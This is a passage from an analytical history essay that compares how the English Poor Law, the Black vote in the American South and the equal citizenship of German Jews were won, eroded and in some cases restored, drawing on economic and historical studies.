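*Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Chapman 2020) describes how landowners, rather than the middle class, took control of the new boards that ran poor relief under the act of 1834. The number of votes a person had for the guardians increased with the value of their property, up to twelve for someone who both owned and occupied it. There was no secret ballot, poorer people could not stand for election, and local magistrates, who were mostly landowners, sat on the boards without being elected. Power over relief passed from the farmers who had used relief to keep their workers through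 the winter to landlords who wanted lower taxes on land.

There is good evidence that machines contributed to the riots, and fairly good evidence that the riots helped the reformers win in 1831. It is a rather weak inference that new voters then caused the cuts. It is more plausible that the riots led more directly to the royal commission, though this rests on historians' judgement about motives and nobody has measured it. It is also doubtful that labourers lost relief because farmers no longer needed them. Threshing machines spread for two decades while relief stayed high, and the cuts came only when people who didn't employ the labourers took charge.

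Parliament and the press were working normally in 1834, which should have helped protect the norm, according to Sauer's institutional account. But they answered to a small part of the population, and people who depended on relief could not vote for either the old Parliament or the new one.

### Was the old system harmful?

Many reformers believed they were helping the poor. Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham, Malthus and David Ricardo all thought that the old Poor Law made poverty worse. One charge was that it depressed wages, which wage supplements could do. If the scale guaranteed a family 10 shillings a week, the parish would add 2 when a farmer paid 8, and 4 when he cut the wage to 6. The family would get the same either way, so the labourer would have little reason to resist the cut or look for a better employer.

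But the timing fits poorly. In fifteen southern grain counties, labourers' real wages fell by about 19 per cent between the late 1760s and 1795, before the Speenhamland scale existed, and then stayed level until the 1820s. Boyer puts more weight on the decline of cottage industries such as wool spinning, which had employed women and children. In the 1960s the economist Mark Blaug argued that relief was a response to low wages and unemployment, and that the commissioners had mistaken the effect for the cause. The historian R. H. Tawney called their report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical". In their own inquiry into the riots, low wages and unemployment were blamed in 300 of 410 cases.

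In Boyer's account, farmers laid off more men in winter because the parish would support them, which partly supports the critics of relief. Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, used the large differences in generosity between parishes to test whether relief did much damage to the economy. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, cutting it should have raised landowners' income by about as much as the poor lost. If it also discouraged work, cutting it should have produced an extra gain in rents and wages where relief had been most generous, but they found no sign of such a gain.

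### How much relief survived

The reversal was partial. Resistance in the industrial north delayed the new system there, and rules that banned relief outside the workhouse made exceptions for sickness and "sudden and urgent necessity". In 1841 about 85 per cent of recipients still lived at home. That figure overstates how lenient the system was, because it leaves out everyone who refused the workhouse and got nothing. It also includes many people who were old, sick or very young, and the workhouse rule was not aimed at them.

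Historians still disagree about whether outdoor relief for able-bodied men had ended by 1850. Some cite the falling numbers in official statistics as proof that it had. Others think guardians evaded the rules, and a study of three London parishes and six provincial towns around 1850 found that most working-age men who got help received it outside the workhouse. But spending fell so far that the rules must have had some effect.

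A second round of cuts came in the 1870s without any new law. Encouraged by central officials and a private charity, the Charity Organisation Society, guardians across the country restricted outdoor relief for all kinds of people, including the old, and the number receiving it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. Before 1870 much of the working class had regarded relief as an entitlement, but by the end of the century most workers thought it shameful. In York in 1900, 7,230 people lived in severe poverty, and fewer than half that number received any relief during the year.

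### How a right to support returned

Voters began the recovery of poor relief. Most farm labourers' households gained a parliamentary vote in 1884, and in 1894 Parliament introduced one vote per voter and a secret ballot for elections to the boards of guardians. Chapman compared 225 rural unions before and after 1894 and found that spending rose everywhere, and more where inequality was greater. Labourers seldom had the time or money to serve as guardians, so farmers took most of the landowners' seats. In the published version of the study (2026), Chapman also reports that spending grew less where landed families still held political power.

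Parliament then built new forms of support outside the Poor Law, partly to spare people its stigma. It introduced school meals in 1906, pensions for poor people over 70 in 1908, and sickness and unemployment insurance for many workers in 1911. Britain was at peace and had seen no revolt like Swing for decades, so votes explain these laws better than war or fear of unrest. However, the poor health of Boer War recruits had strengthened the case for school meals.

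War and unrest probably mattered more after 1918, when governments worried about unemployed former soldiers. Parliament extended unemployment insurance to most workers in 1920. Mass unemployment still forced many people back onto poor relief, and guardians gave most of them help at home because the workhouses could not have held them. The Second World War made people more willing to share risks and pay higher taxes, but the last of the Poor Law stayed in force until 1948. The Labour government elected by a landslide in 1945 repealed it through the National Assistance Act, 114 years after Parliament had cut relief back.

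## The American South, 1865–1908: Black citizens lose the vote

English farm labourers got better poor relief once they could vote. In the American South, Black men won the vote within a few years of emancipation and used it to build schools. They then lost it for more than half a century, although the constitutional amendment that protected it stayed in force throughout.

### What Black Southerners had won

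Three amendments to the US Constitution followed the Civil War. The Thirteenth (1865) abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. The Fourteenth (1868) gave freed people citizenship and promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. The Fifteenth (1870) barred the federal government and the states from denying a citizen the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude".

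In 1867, Congress put most of the defeated South under military rule and ordered elections in which Black men could vote. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) reports that as late as 1876, about 75 per cent of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and 78 per cent in South Carolina. In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black. Voters across the South elected roughly 2,000 Black officeholders between 1865 and 1877, according to a *Mother Jones* article quoted in *Undaunted* (Rubin, 2026).

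The new governments taxed property to pay for public schools, which had barely existed in the South before. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) compares counties by the presence of federal troops and of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves. Black people made larger economic gains where federal enforcement was stronger, and the difference lasted until at least the early twentieth century. World Policy Conference's *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South*, a summary of the same research, adds that Black people in those counties were more likely to own homes and farms. The gains were smaller in the cotton plantation districts.

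Black citizens' right to vote had the strongest protection American law could give, but it was not a settled norm in the South. Federal soldiers had imposed it, and most white men with power there had never accepted it. The right lasted as long as people outside the South were willing to enforce it.

### Violence, withdrawal and fraud

The Ku Klux Klan and later the White Leagues, both white paramilitary groups, beat and murdered Black voters and Republican officials. Congress responded with the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, which let federal officers police elections and prosecute the Klan. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, armed white men killed dozens of Black men in a dispute over who had won an election. Federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers, but the Supreme Court threw out the convictions in 1876, partly because the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private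 citizens.

As the federal government withdrew its troops, the Democrats, then the party of the white planters, took back one state after another. The Republican Rutherford Hayes became president after the disputed election of 1876. In April 1877 he ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses in South Carolina and Louisiana back to barracks, and the last Republican governments in the South then collapsed.

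Black Southerners continued to vote after 1877. Eleven served in Congress between 1877 and 1901, and in the 1880s the Democrats' opponents won between a third and half of the vote for governor. Democrats kept power by redrawing districts, stuffing ballot boxes and threatening voters. They had to repeat this at every election, and federal prosecutors continued to bring cases. The Populists, a farmers' party, then began to compete for Black votes and in some states allied with the Republicans.

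Democrats could achieve a more permanent solution by changing the law, provided the federal government did not interfere. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen federal supervision of elections, but Democrats blocked it in the Senate. In 1894 they repealed much of the Enforcement Acts. Republicans, by then more concerned with the Northern economy and foreign policy, let it happen.

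### The new constitutions

Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 that kept most Black men from voting, and other Southern states did the same through new constitutions or amendments until 1908. The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race, so they used tests that didn't mention it.

Most Southern states relied on poll taxes and literacy tests. A poll tax was at most two dollars a year, but farm workers who lived on credit rarely had cash, and many states required payment six to nine months before the election. Some also required a man to pay the tax for every earlier year he had lived there. A literacy test usually required him to read part of a constitution to the registrar's satisfaction. In Georgia he had to read and write any paragraph the registrar chose.

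These rules would also have excluded many poor white men. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 therefore exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote a few months after that date. This "grandfather clause", reproduced in History Matters, required men to register under it by 1 September 1898. Thomas Semmes, who chaired the convention's judiciary committee, described the goal as white supremacy so far as the law and the Constitution allowed, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*. The convention put the state constitution into effect without a popular vote.

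| Year | Registered Black voters in Louisiana |
| --- | --- |
| 1896 | about 130,000 |
| 1900 | 5,320 |
| 1904 | 1,342 |
| 1922 | 598 |

The figures for 1900 and 1922 come from 64 Parishes, which also reports 125,437 white voters after the new registration. The exact number for 1904 comes from a revision guide, SimpleStudy's *Excluding Black Voters (Edexcel A-Level History)*, and the Equal Justice Initiative gives it as about 1,000. The figure for 1896 is probably inflated. Louisiana had some 650,000 Black residents, of whom perhaps 150,000 were men old enough to vote, so 130,000 would mean almost all of them had registered. Election officials who stuffed ballot boxes also had reason to pad the rolls. But even if the true number was half as large, Black registration had still fallen by about 98 per cent by 1904.

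Louisiana still counted its Black residents when it divided up seats in the legislature, so white voters in mostly Black parishes gained power. White Southerners gained power in Congress the same way. Before the war, the slave states had received seats for three-fifths of their slaves, and now Black residents who could not vote counted in full. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denied men the vote was supposed to lose seats in proportion, but Congress never applied this rule.

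### *Giles v. Harris*

According to Dickinson College's *Giles v. Harris (1903)* (2010), Jackson Giles voted in Montgomery, Alabama, from 1871 to 1901. Alabama then adopted a constitution that, until harder tests began in 1903, let registrars enrol men of "good character" as voters for life. Montgomery's registrars refused to enrol Giles, so he sued in federal court for himself and more than 5,000 other Black residents, asking the court to order the registrars to enrol them.

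The Supreme Court rejected Giles's case by six votes to three in April 1903. Writing for the majority, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two main reasons. If the whole system of registration was a fraud on the Constitution, as Giles alleged, judges who added his name to the list would be taking part in the fraud. And if most white people in Alabama were determined to keep Black people from voting, a court order would achieve nothing unless federal judges supervised the state's elections. Holmes called such an order "an empty form" in the passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Giles v. Harris, 1903*.

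Holmes told Giles to seek relief from the people of Alabama or from Congress. In *The Court*, the historian Eric Foner objects that the case was about who counted as the people of Alabama. Congress had abandoned enforcement nine years earlier. Holmes's first reason had the strange result that the more thoroughly a state excluded Black voters, the less a court could do for any of them. His second was more realistic, since enforcing an order would have required federal officers and perhaps soldiers, and no president was offering them.

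The three Reconstruction amendments remained unchanged. Southern politicians could nonetheless disenfranchise Black citizens openly, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1898 that Mississippi's voting rules were valid on their face. Bonaparte, by contrast, had kept his order on Guadeloupe secret because it broke the law.

### The planters' interest

After emancipation, planters had to pay people they had forced to work, and many freed people chose to work fewer hours or for themselves. Southern legislatures tried to limit that freedom as early as 1865 with the "Black Codes", under which a Black person without a labour contract could be arrested for vagrancy. Congress overrode these laws, but Democrats passed similar ones once they regained power.

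Some of the later laws made it an offence to hire a worker who was under contract to someone else, and others imposed heavy licence fees on recruiters from other states. These laws stopped planters from bidding against each other for workers, which was also the purpose of the Bohemian laws that made landlords return one another's runaway serfs. States also leased prisoners to plantations, mines and railways. The Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment allowed this convict leasing, which gave sheriffs and employers a reason to want more arrests. Alabama was the last state to end it, in 1928.

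Planters cared who controlled elections because voters chose the sheriffs, legislators and often the judges who ran this system, as well as the officials who taxed land. But labour costs alone don't explain the new constitutions. Planters had wanted cheap labour since 1865, and the change in the 1890s came after the Populist challenge and the end of federal enforcement. Many poor white men also supported disfranchisement, even though cheap Black labour could lower their wages and the laws took the vote from some of them.

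Black Southerners could still sometimes move away, which gave them some bargaining power. Thousands left for Kansas in 1879 and 1880. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent, J. Y. Joyner, warned that further cuts to Black schools would drive the best workers out of the state. The ability to leave could therefore protect a few services after Black citizens lost the vote, though much less well than the vote had.

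### What the loss of the vote cost

Naidu estimated the effects of disfranchisement by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. The counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests at different times.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of each additional poll tax or literacy test |
| --- | --- |
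| Turnout for president | 8–12% lower |
| Turnout for Congress | 10–15% lower |
| Turnout for governor | 20–22% lower |
| Teachers per Black child | 10–23% lower |
| Teachers per white child | no significant change |
| Farm value per acre | about 3% higher |
| Black population | 3–4% lower |

The turnout figures cover voters of all races, so they understate the effect on Black men. If Black men had cast 40 per cent of the votes and all the lost votes were theirs, a 20 per cent fall in total turnout would mean that half of Black voters had stopped voting.

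Scholars have long disagreed about how much the laws mattered. The political scientist V. O. Key thought they mostly confirmed what violence and fraud had already achieved, whereas the historian J. Morgan Kousser held that they caused much of the fall in turnout. *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* also describes Kousser's position. Naidu's results support Kousser, because turnout fell right after the laws passed and had not previously been falling faster in the counties they affected than elsewhere. But the estimated effects are too small to explain the whole collapse. Violence and fraud had already removed many Black voters, and registrars could turn others away regardless of the written rules.

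Naidu also estimates how much each group gained or lost. Because land cannot move, a rise in its price shows what its owners gained. Naidu estimates workers' losses as the pay cut that would have driven out as many of them as actually left. By this method, Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income and landowners gained about 12 per cent, while poor white people gained little.

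When Naidu includes every Southern county, the effects on turnout and schools remain, but the effect on land values shrinks by about half and is no longer statistically significant, and the Black share of the population does not fall. Comparing neighbouring counties may exaggerate the effects on land values and population share, since a family that crosses the border lowers the population of one county in the pair and raises that of the other. States may also have passed other laws at the same time. It is therefore fairly certain that disfranchisement damaged Black schools, but less certain how much it enriched landowners.

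### Attitudes that lasted

White hostility towards Black people outlasted the system that had rewarded it. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2015) compared surveys of more than 36,000 white Southerners from 2006 to 2011 with the share of each county's population held in slavery in 1860. Where that share was 20 percentage points higher, white people's support for affirmative action was 2.7 percentage points lower, their identification as Democrats was 2.6 percentage points lower, and their racial resentment was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale. Party identification and views on affirmative action are imperfect measures of hostility because they can have other causes. A smaller survey that measured directly how warmly people felt towards each race had a similar result, but it covered only 56 counties.

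Acharya and colleagues argue that most of the difference arose after emancipation. In presidential elections before the war, counties with many slaves voted much like the rest of the South. The gap opened after the war and was widest when most states had poll taxes. Disenfranchisement itself explains part of that pattern, though, because the returns include Black voters, and removing them would raise the Democratic share most where they were most numerous.

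The three researchers had set out a mechanism in *Attitudes Shaped by Violence* (2013). Using violence to keep Black wages down has drawbacks for the perpetrator, while every white employer nearby benefits, so a self-interested person would leave it to others. In their model, people instead copy whichever neighbour in their parents' generation did best, and violence spreads as long as it is profitable. People who commit it adopt hostile beliefs to reduce the conflict between their conduct and their conscience. Their children start with those beliefs and can change them only a little. When violence is no longer profitable, it begins to decline, but average hostility can keep rising for a while and takes longer to disappear.

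The surveys offer some evidence that families passed these attitudes on. The link with slavery was much weaker among white immigrants and their children. It was just as strong among white Southerners born after the mid-1960s as among older ones.

### Tractors and sharecroppers

If planters promoted hostility because they needed cheap labour, that hostility should have faded sooner where machines replaced workers. Acharya and colleagues tested this using the growth in tractor numbers in each county between 1930 and 1940. In counties with no growth, a slave share 10 percentage points higher in 1860 was associated with a 1.9-point lower share of white people who are Democrats today. In counties with the fastest growth, the difference was only 0.34 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for affirmative action and racial resentment were similar.

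This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because nobody surveyed white attitudes in these counties in 1930. The study shows that slavery predicts today's attitudes less well where farms mechanised early, but it doesn't show that hostility fell. By the study's estimates, faster mechanisation went with friendlier attitudes only in counties where more than about a fifth to a quarter of the population had been enslaved. Below that level it went with slightly more hostile attitudes, although for most counties the effect of tractors was not statistically significant in either direction.

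Mechanisation also drove Black people away. Most Black farmers were tenants or sharecroppers, who worked a landowner's plot for part of the crop. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton, and many evicted their sharecroppers and bought tractors. Acharya and colleagues checked whether white residents had become less hostile simply because fewer Black people lived nearby. They found that the link with slavery was, if anything, stronger where the Black share of the population had fallen most. They also considered whether more tolerant counties had bought tractors first. They think not, partly because many early buyers were reacting to the Mississippi flood of 1927.

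Those answers help defend the claim about white attitudes, but they don't show that mechanisation helped the sharecroppers. A family that a landowner no longer needed was less likely to be forced to stay, but it could lose its home and income in the same season. The millions who moved to Northern cities could vote there, which gave national politicians a reason to care about civil rights. Planters' reduced need for labour did not restore the vote to those who stayed. By the mid-1960s machines picked most of the South's cotton, yet Pildes (2000) reports that only 6.7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote just before the Voting Rights Act.

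### The vote restored

For decades, lawsuits removed one barrier at a time. The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, long after Louisiana's had served its purpose. Louisiana later had registrars test how well applicants could interpret the constitution. Federal judges did not ban this test until 1963, when Judge John Minor Wisdom described a wall between the state's registered voters and its eligible but unregistered Black citizens.

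Black Southerners organised registration drives and marches, and in March 1965 television showed Alabama police beating marchers at Selma. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. The act suspended literacy tests in most of the South, let the government send federal examiners to register voters, and required states with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. This "preclearance" stopped officials from simply replacing one banned test with another. It was close to the supervision Holmes had said would be necessary. Black registration in Mississippi reached nearly 60 per cent within four years, according to *How Voting Rights Impacted the 2026 Midterms* (Morris, 2026).

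Campaigners achieved this through persuasion and protest, without another war, which counts in favour of the institutional account of moral progress. But they had to persuade people outside the South, because Southern state governments were still elected by voters who did not include most Black citizens. The effects were also gradual. Wright, an economic historian, notes that the gap in turnout between North and South did not close completely until 2014.

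The Voting Rights Act had looked settled for years, and in 2006 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to renew preclearance. The Supreme Court ended preclearance in practice in 2013, when it struck down the formula that decided which states were covered in *Shelby County v. Holder*. In 2021 the Court made it harder to challenge voting restrictions under Section 2, the act's nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting.

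The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed Section 2 again on 29 April, by six votes to three, in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). After Congress amended the section in 1982, voters could challenge an electoral map because of its results, without proving discriminatory intent. They must now show facts that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. They must also separate race from party, which is difficult in states where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the South has changed greatly since 1965.

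In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power" without legal consequence, as JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) described the decision as stopping short of gutting Section 2. The law's bans on literacy tests and poll taxes remain, so Black citizens can still register and vote, which most could not do in 1908. The new danger is that legislatures will draw districts where the candidates Black voters prefer rarely win. Louisiana's 1898 convention might have failed an intent test, because its members stated their purpose openly. But modern legislators can say they are targeting Democrats, and federal courts have refused since 2019 to hear complaints about partisan maps.

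Six Southern states redrew their congressional districts after the ruling. Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports that Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of them in the November elections, partly because Black turnout was very high. Mississippi elected Scott Colom, the first Black senator chosen by its voters. The number of Black House members will still fall from 63 to 60, partly because of retirements (NPR, *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*, 2026). The largest fall on record was four, after the 1876 election. Travis Crum, a law professor quoted by Schoenherr, thinks nobody can know whether turnout will stay so high, and he expects the maps drawn after the 2030 census to look very different.

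## Germany, 1918–1945: equal citizenship destroyed by a concentrated state

The equal citizenship of German Jews looked far more secure than the Black vote had in the American South, where most white people with power had never accepted it. It had been the law for more than sixty years, under an empire and then a republic, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. His government began to dismantle it 67 days later. By 1945 the regime and its helpers had murdered about six million Jews across Europe.

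### Equal in law

Many German states had granted Jews rights during the Napoleonic period and taken them back after 1815. A more lasting change came in July 1869, when the North German Confederation, a union of states led by Prussia, abolished every restriction on civil rights that depended on religion. Its *Law Concerning the Equality of all Religions with Respect to Civil Rights*, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images, specifically opened state parliaments and public office to people of any faith. The new German Empire adopted the same rule in April 1871 and extended it to Bavaria that month, according to the Center for Israel Education. The Weimar Republic's 1919 constitution, written mostly by Hugo Preuß, who came from a Jewish family, declared all Germans equal before the law and admitted all citizens to public office on merit.

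No national government before 1933 tried to repeal Jewish equality, so it was a settled norm in law. But officials did not always observe it. From the mid-1880s until the First World War, the Prussian army appointed almost no practising Jews as reserve officers.

Some 100,000 Jews served in the German army during the First World War and about 12,000 died, according to the National Library of Israel's *World War I*. In October 1916 the Prussian War Ministry ordered a count of Jewish soldiers after antisemites in the army and parliament complained that Jews were avoiding the front. 1914-1918-online's *Judenzählung (Jewish Census)* (2015) reports that the count found no evidence of this and that the ministry kept the results secret. A later war minister admitted in a letter that the charge was unfounded, but few people heard about it. The public knew only that the government had thought the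 accusation worth investigating. After the defeat of 1918, nationalists made the accusation part of the myth that Jews and socialists had betrayed the army. In 1922 right-wing extremists murdered the Jewish foreign minister, Walther Rathenau.

Local traditions of hostility were much older. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied 325 towns where Jews had lived in the Middle Ages. During the Black Death, people in many of these towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in those towns as in the others, and the Nazi share of the vote in 1928 was one and a half times as high. The link was weaker in trading cities and in places that had grown quickly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth cannot distinguish hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general, and a tradition six centuries old cannot explain why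 equality fell in 1933. But the study does show that some local hatreds survived sixty years of equal citizenship.

### From emergency decree to genocide

| Date | Step | Time since Hitler took office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February 1933 | An emergency decree suspends personal liberty, free speech and free assembly | 29 days |
| 23 March 1933 | The Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws without parliament | 52 days |
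| 7 April 1933 | A law dismisses most Jewish civil servants | 67 days |
| 14 July 1933 | The Nazi Party becomes the only legal party | 5 months |
| 15 September 1935 | The Nuremberg Laws reduce Jews from citizens to subjects | 2 years 7 months |
| 9–10 November 1938 | Nazis burn synagogues across the country, and police send about 30,000 Jewish men to camps | 5 years 9 months |
| 20 December 1938 | Labour offices receive orders to put unemployed Jews to forced work | nearly 6 years |
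| June 1941 | German units begin mass shootings of Jews in the Soviet Union | 8 years 5 months |
| October 1941 | Mass deportations from Germany begin, and the regime bans Jewish emigration | 8 years 9 months |

The February decree followed a fire that destroyed much of the Reichstag, the parliament building. The Nazis blamed the fire on a Communist plot and used it to arrest roughly 4,000 Communists and Social Democrats, according to the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous' *This Month in Holocaust History* (2025). The decree rested on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president suspend seven listed articles in an emergency. *The Weimar Constitution*, published by German History in Documents and Images, shows that the list included neither equality before the law nor equal access to public office. To remove those rights with any appearance of legality, Hitler needed power to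 override the constitution.

The Enabling Act gave him that power. It needed the consent of two-thirds of the members present, and it passed by 444 votes to 94, with SS men in the building to intimidate opponents. All 81 Communist members and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were absent, most of them in custody or in hiding. The 444 votes included 73 from the Catholic Centre Party, whose leaders had accepted Hitler's promises to respect the churches and the courts. Either the absences or the Centre's consent would have been enough to pass the act. The 444 votes were more than two-thirds even of the full house of 647, and if the Centre had voted against the act, it would still have passed by 371 to 167 because so many opponents were missing.

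The civil service law of 7 April was the first major Nazi law to target Jews for being Jewish (Holocaust Encyclopedia, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*). It exempted war veterans, officials who had served since August 1914, and anyone whose father or son had died in the war. President Hindenburg, a field marshal, had asked for these exemptions. A similar law for lawyers let nearly 70 per cent of Jewish lawyers keep their licences (3,167 of 4,585, by the historian Saul Friedländer's count), partly because so many had served at the front. The exemptions made the laws look moderate, but the government dismissed the remaining Jewish officials at the end of 1935 and barred the remaining lawyers in 1938.

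The Nuremberg Laws also banned marriage and sex between Jews and people "of German blood". Much of the pressure for anti-Jewish measures came from below. According to the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Antisemitic Legislation 1933–1939*, national, state and municipal authorities adopted hundreds of them in six years. Many people profited. Non-Jewish doctors and lawyers lost competitors, buyers took over Jewish firms for far less than they were worth, and the treasury heavily taxed Jews who emigrated. More than half of Germany's roughly 500,000 Jews left before the state banned emigration in 1941, though many countries admitted few.

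### Workers the regime killed

In the American South, planters kept enslaved people alive because their labour was valuable. Germany was very short of workers during the war. By August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war worked there, most of them under compulsion, and they made up about a quarter of the workforce.

The need for labour sometimes saved lives. About two million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. The government then decided that it needed the survivors as workers and began to feed them somewhat better. For Jews, the need for labour usually only delayed death. In November 1943, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish labourers near Lublin in Poland in two days, although many of them were making goods for the German forces. This is hard to reconcile with Morris's theory that values follow economic usefulness,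 since the killing wasted labour that the regime badly needed.

### Hard times and the Nazi vote

The Nazi Party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928. Its share rose to 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, while unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. But the unemployed were more likely to vote Communist, so economists have looked for other ways the Depression helped Hitler.

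Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree. Between 1930 and 1932, real spending fell by 8 per cent in the states and 14 per cent in the national government. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a hundred cities and a thousand districts across the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest link with Nazi voting, and tax increases mattered more in places with many self-employed people.

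Cities in deeper trouble might have cut more and also voted Nazi for reasons other than the cuts. The study therefore used the fact that Brüning's national cuts hit cities harder if they already relied on national transfers. It also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, and both methods gave similar results. However, its figures start with the election of September 1930, when the first austerity plan was only two months old and the party's vote jumped from 2.6 to 18.3 per cent. Austerity can explain little of that jump, though it may help explain the party's later growth.

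A banking crisis followed in July 1931, when Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, failed. Its head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the whole crisis. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues compared 209 cities in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*. Between 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 2.9 percentage points more in cities where Danatbank had a branch or many business clients; the average gain was 17.2 points. In cities with a history of antisemitism, the extra gain was about 6 points. The simultaneous failure of Dresdner, another large bank, did similar economic damage but brought no comparable rise in Nazi votes. Hardship seems to have won the party more support where people could blame a Jewish banker for it and were already inclined to blame Jews.

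Danatbank's failure did not decide the election. Just under half of the cities were exposed to it, so on average it added about 1.3 points to the Nazi vote, and the party would still have been the largest by far. (This leaves out any effect the crisis had on the whole country equally, which a comparison between cities can't detect.)

Clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit, which complicates the common belief that a lively civil society protects democracy. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the associations in 229 towns, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' associations. People joined the party at least 15 per cent faster in towns where clubs were one standard deviation denser. Members could spread the party's message among people who already trusted them. Towns that had sent delegates to the democratic congresses of 1848 tended to have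 more clubs in the 1920s, so the clubs probably did not simply reflect an old sympathy for extreme nationalism. In German states with more stable governments, dense clubs did not speed up recruitment. Clubs spread whatever ideas their members brought to them, and whether this threatened democracy depended on how well the state was working.

### Why Germany and not the United States

All three studies compare places within Germany, so they can show where the party did well but not why German democracy collapsed when others survived. Unemployment was also very high in the United States, where voters replaced the president with Franklin Roosevelt and the constitution stayed in place. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared 171 elections in 28 countries and found that the Depression helped the extreme right most where the downturn lasted longest and where democracy was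 new. Germany had been a democracy for little more than a decade.

President Hindenburg, not the voters, put Hitler in office. The Nazi share of the vote fell to 33.1 per cent in November 1932, in the last free election, after Brüning's successor had begun to ease austerity. Hindenburg appointed Hitler two months later because the former chancellor Franz von Papen and other conservatives persuaded him that they could control a cabinet with only three Nazis in it. Parliament was already weak. When it rejected Brüning's austerity decree in 1930, Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decree. Governments had ruled largely by decree ever since, so Germans were used to rule by decree before Hitler took office.

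### Officials, judges and doctors

Hitler still needed functionaries, such as clerks, judges and police officers, to carry out his orders. Most of the civil servants of 1933 had served the republic, and few resigned in protest. Many were conservatives who had never liked democracy. The orders came in legal form through the usual ministries, and anyone who left would have lost a salary and a pension. Interior Ministry officials drafted the Nuremberg Laws, and registry clerks helped people prove their ancestry.

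Judges often went further than the statutes required. Some let "Aryan" spouses end their marriages to Jews because of race before any law allowed it. Only one judge, Lothar Kreyssig, is known to have openly opposed the regime's killing of disabled people. He handled guardianship cases in the town of Brandenburg, and in 1940 he noticed that his wards were dying after officials moved them between institutions. He forbade hospitals to transfer any more of them without his consent and accused one of the programme's leaders of murder. The justice minister pressed him to back down, and the government eventually retired him on a pension.

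About 45 per cent of doctors joined the Nazi Party, a higher share than in most professions. Under a law of July 1933, panels of two doctors and a judge ordered the sterilisation of some 400,000 people they classed as hereditarily ill. From 1940 doctors also selected adult patients for killing in six gas chambers inside Germany. No law allowed the killings, and Hitler had only signed a note authorising chosen doctors to grant incurable patients a "mercy death". The organisers invited doctors to take part instead of ordering them to. Gottfried Ewald, a professor of psychiatry at Göttingen, declined in August 1940 and kept his post.

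### The policemen who could refuse

The best-known evidence on refusal comes from the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101. Its nearly 500 men were mostly middle-aged workers and clerks from Hamburg, too old for the army. Few were committed Nazis when the police drafted them. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. They were to shoot the women, children and old people, and keep the men who could work. Trapp, visibly distressed, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

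About a dozen stepped forward. Others asked to stop after the shooting began, or hid. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot got out of it. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day. Over the next 16 months, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

The men who refused suffered little for it. A lieutenant whom Browning calls Heinz Buchmann said he would not shoot defenceless women and children. He received other duties and was later transferred home. In decades of post-war trials, no defence lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment. Browning thinks pressure from comrades mattered most, because a man who refused left the others to do his share of the shooting. Those who refused usually said they were too weak, which avoided criticising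 the men who took part.

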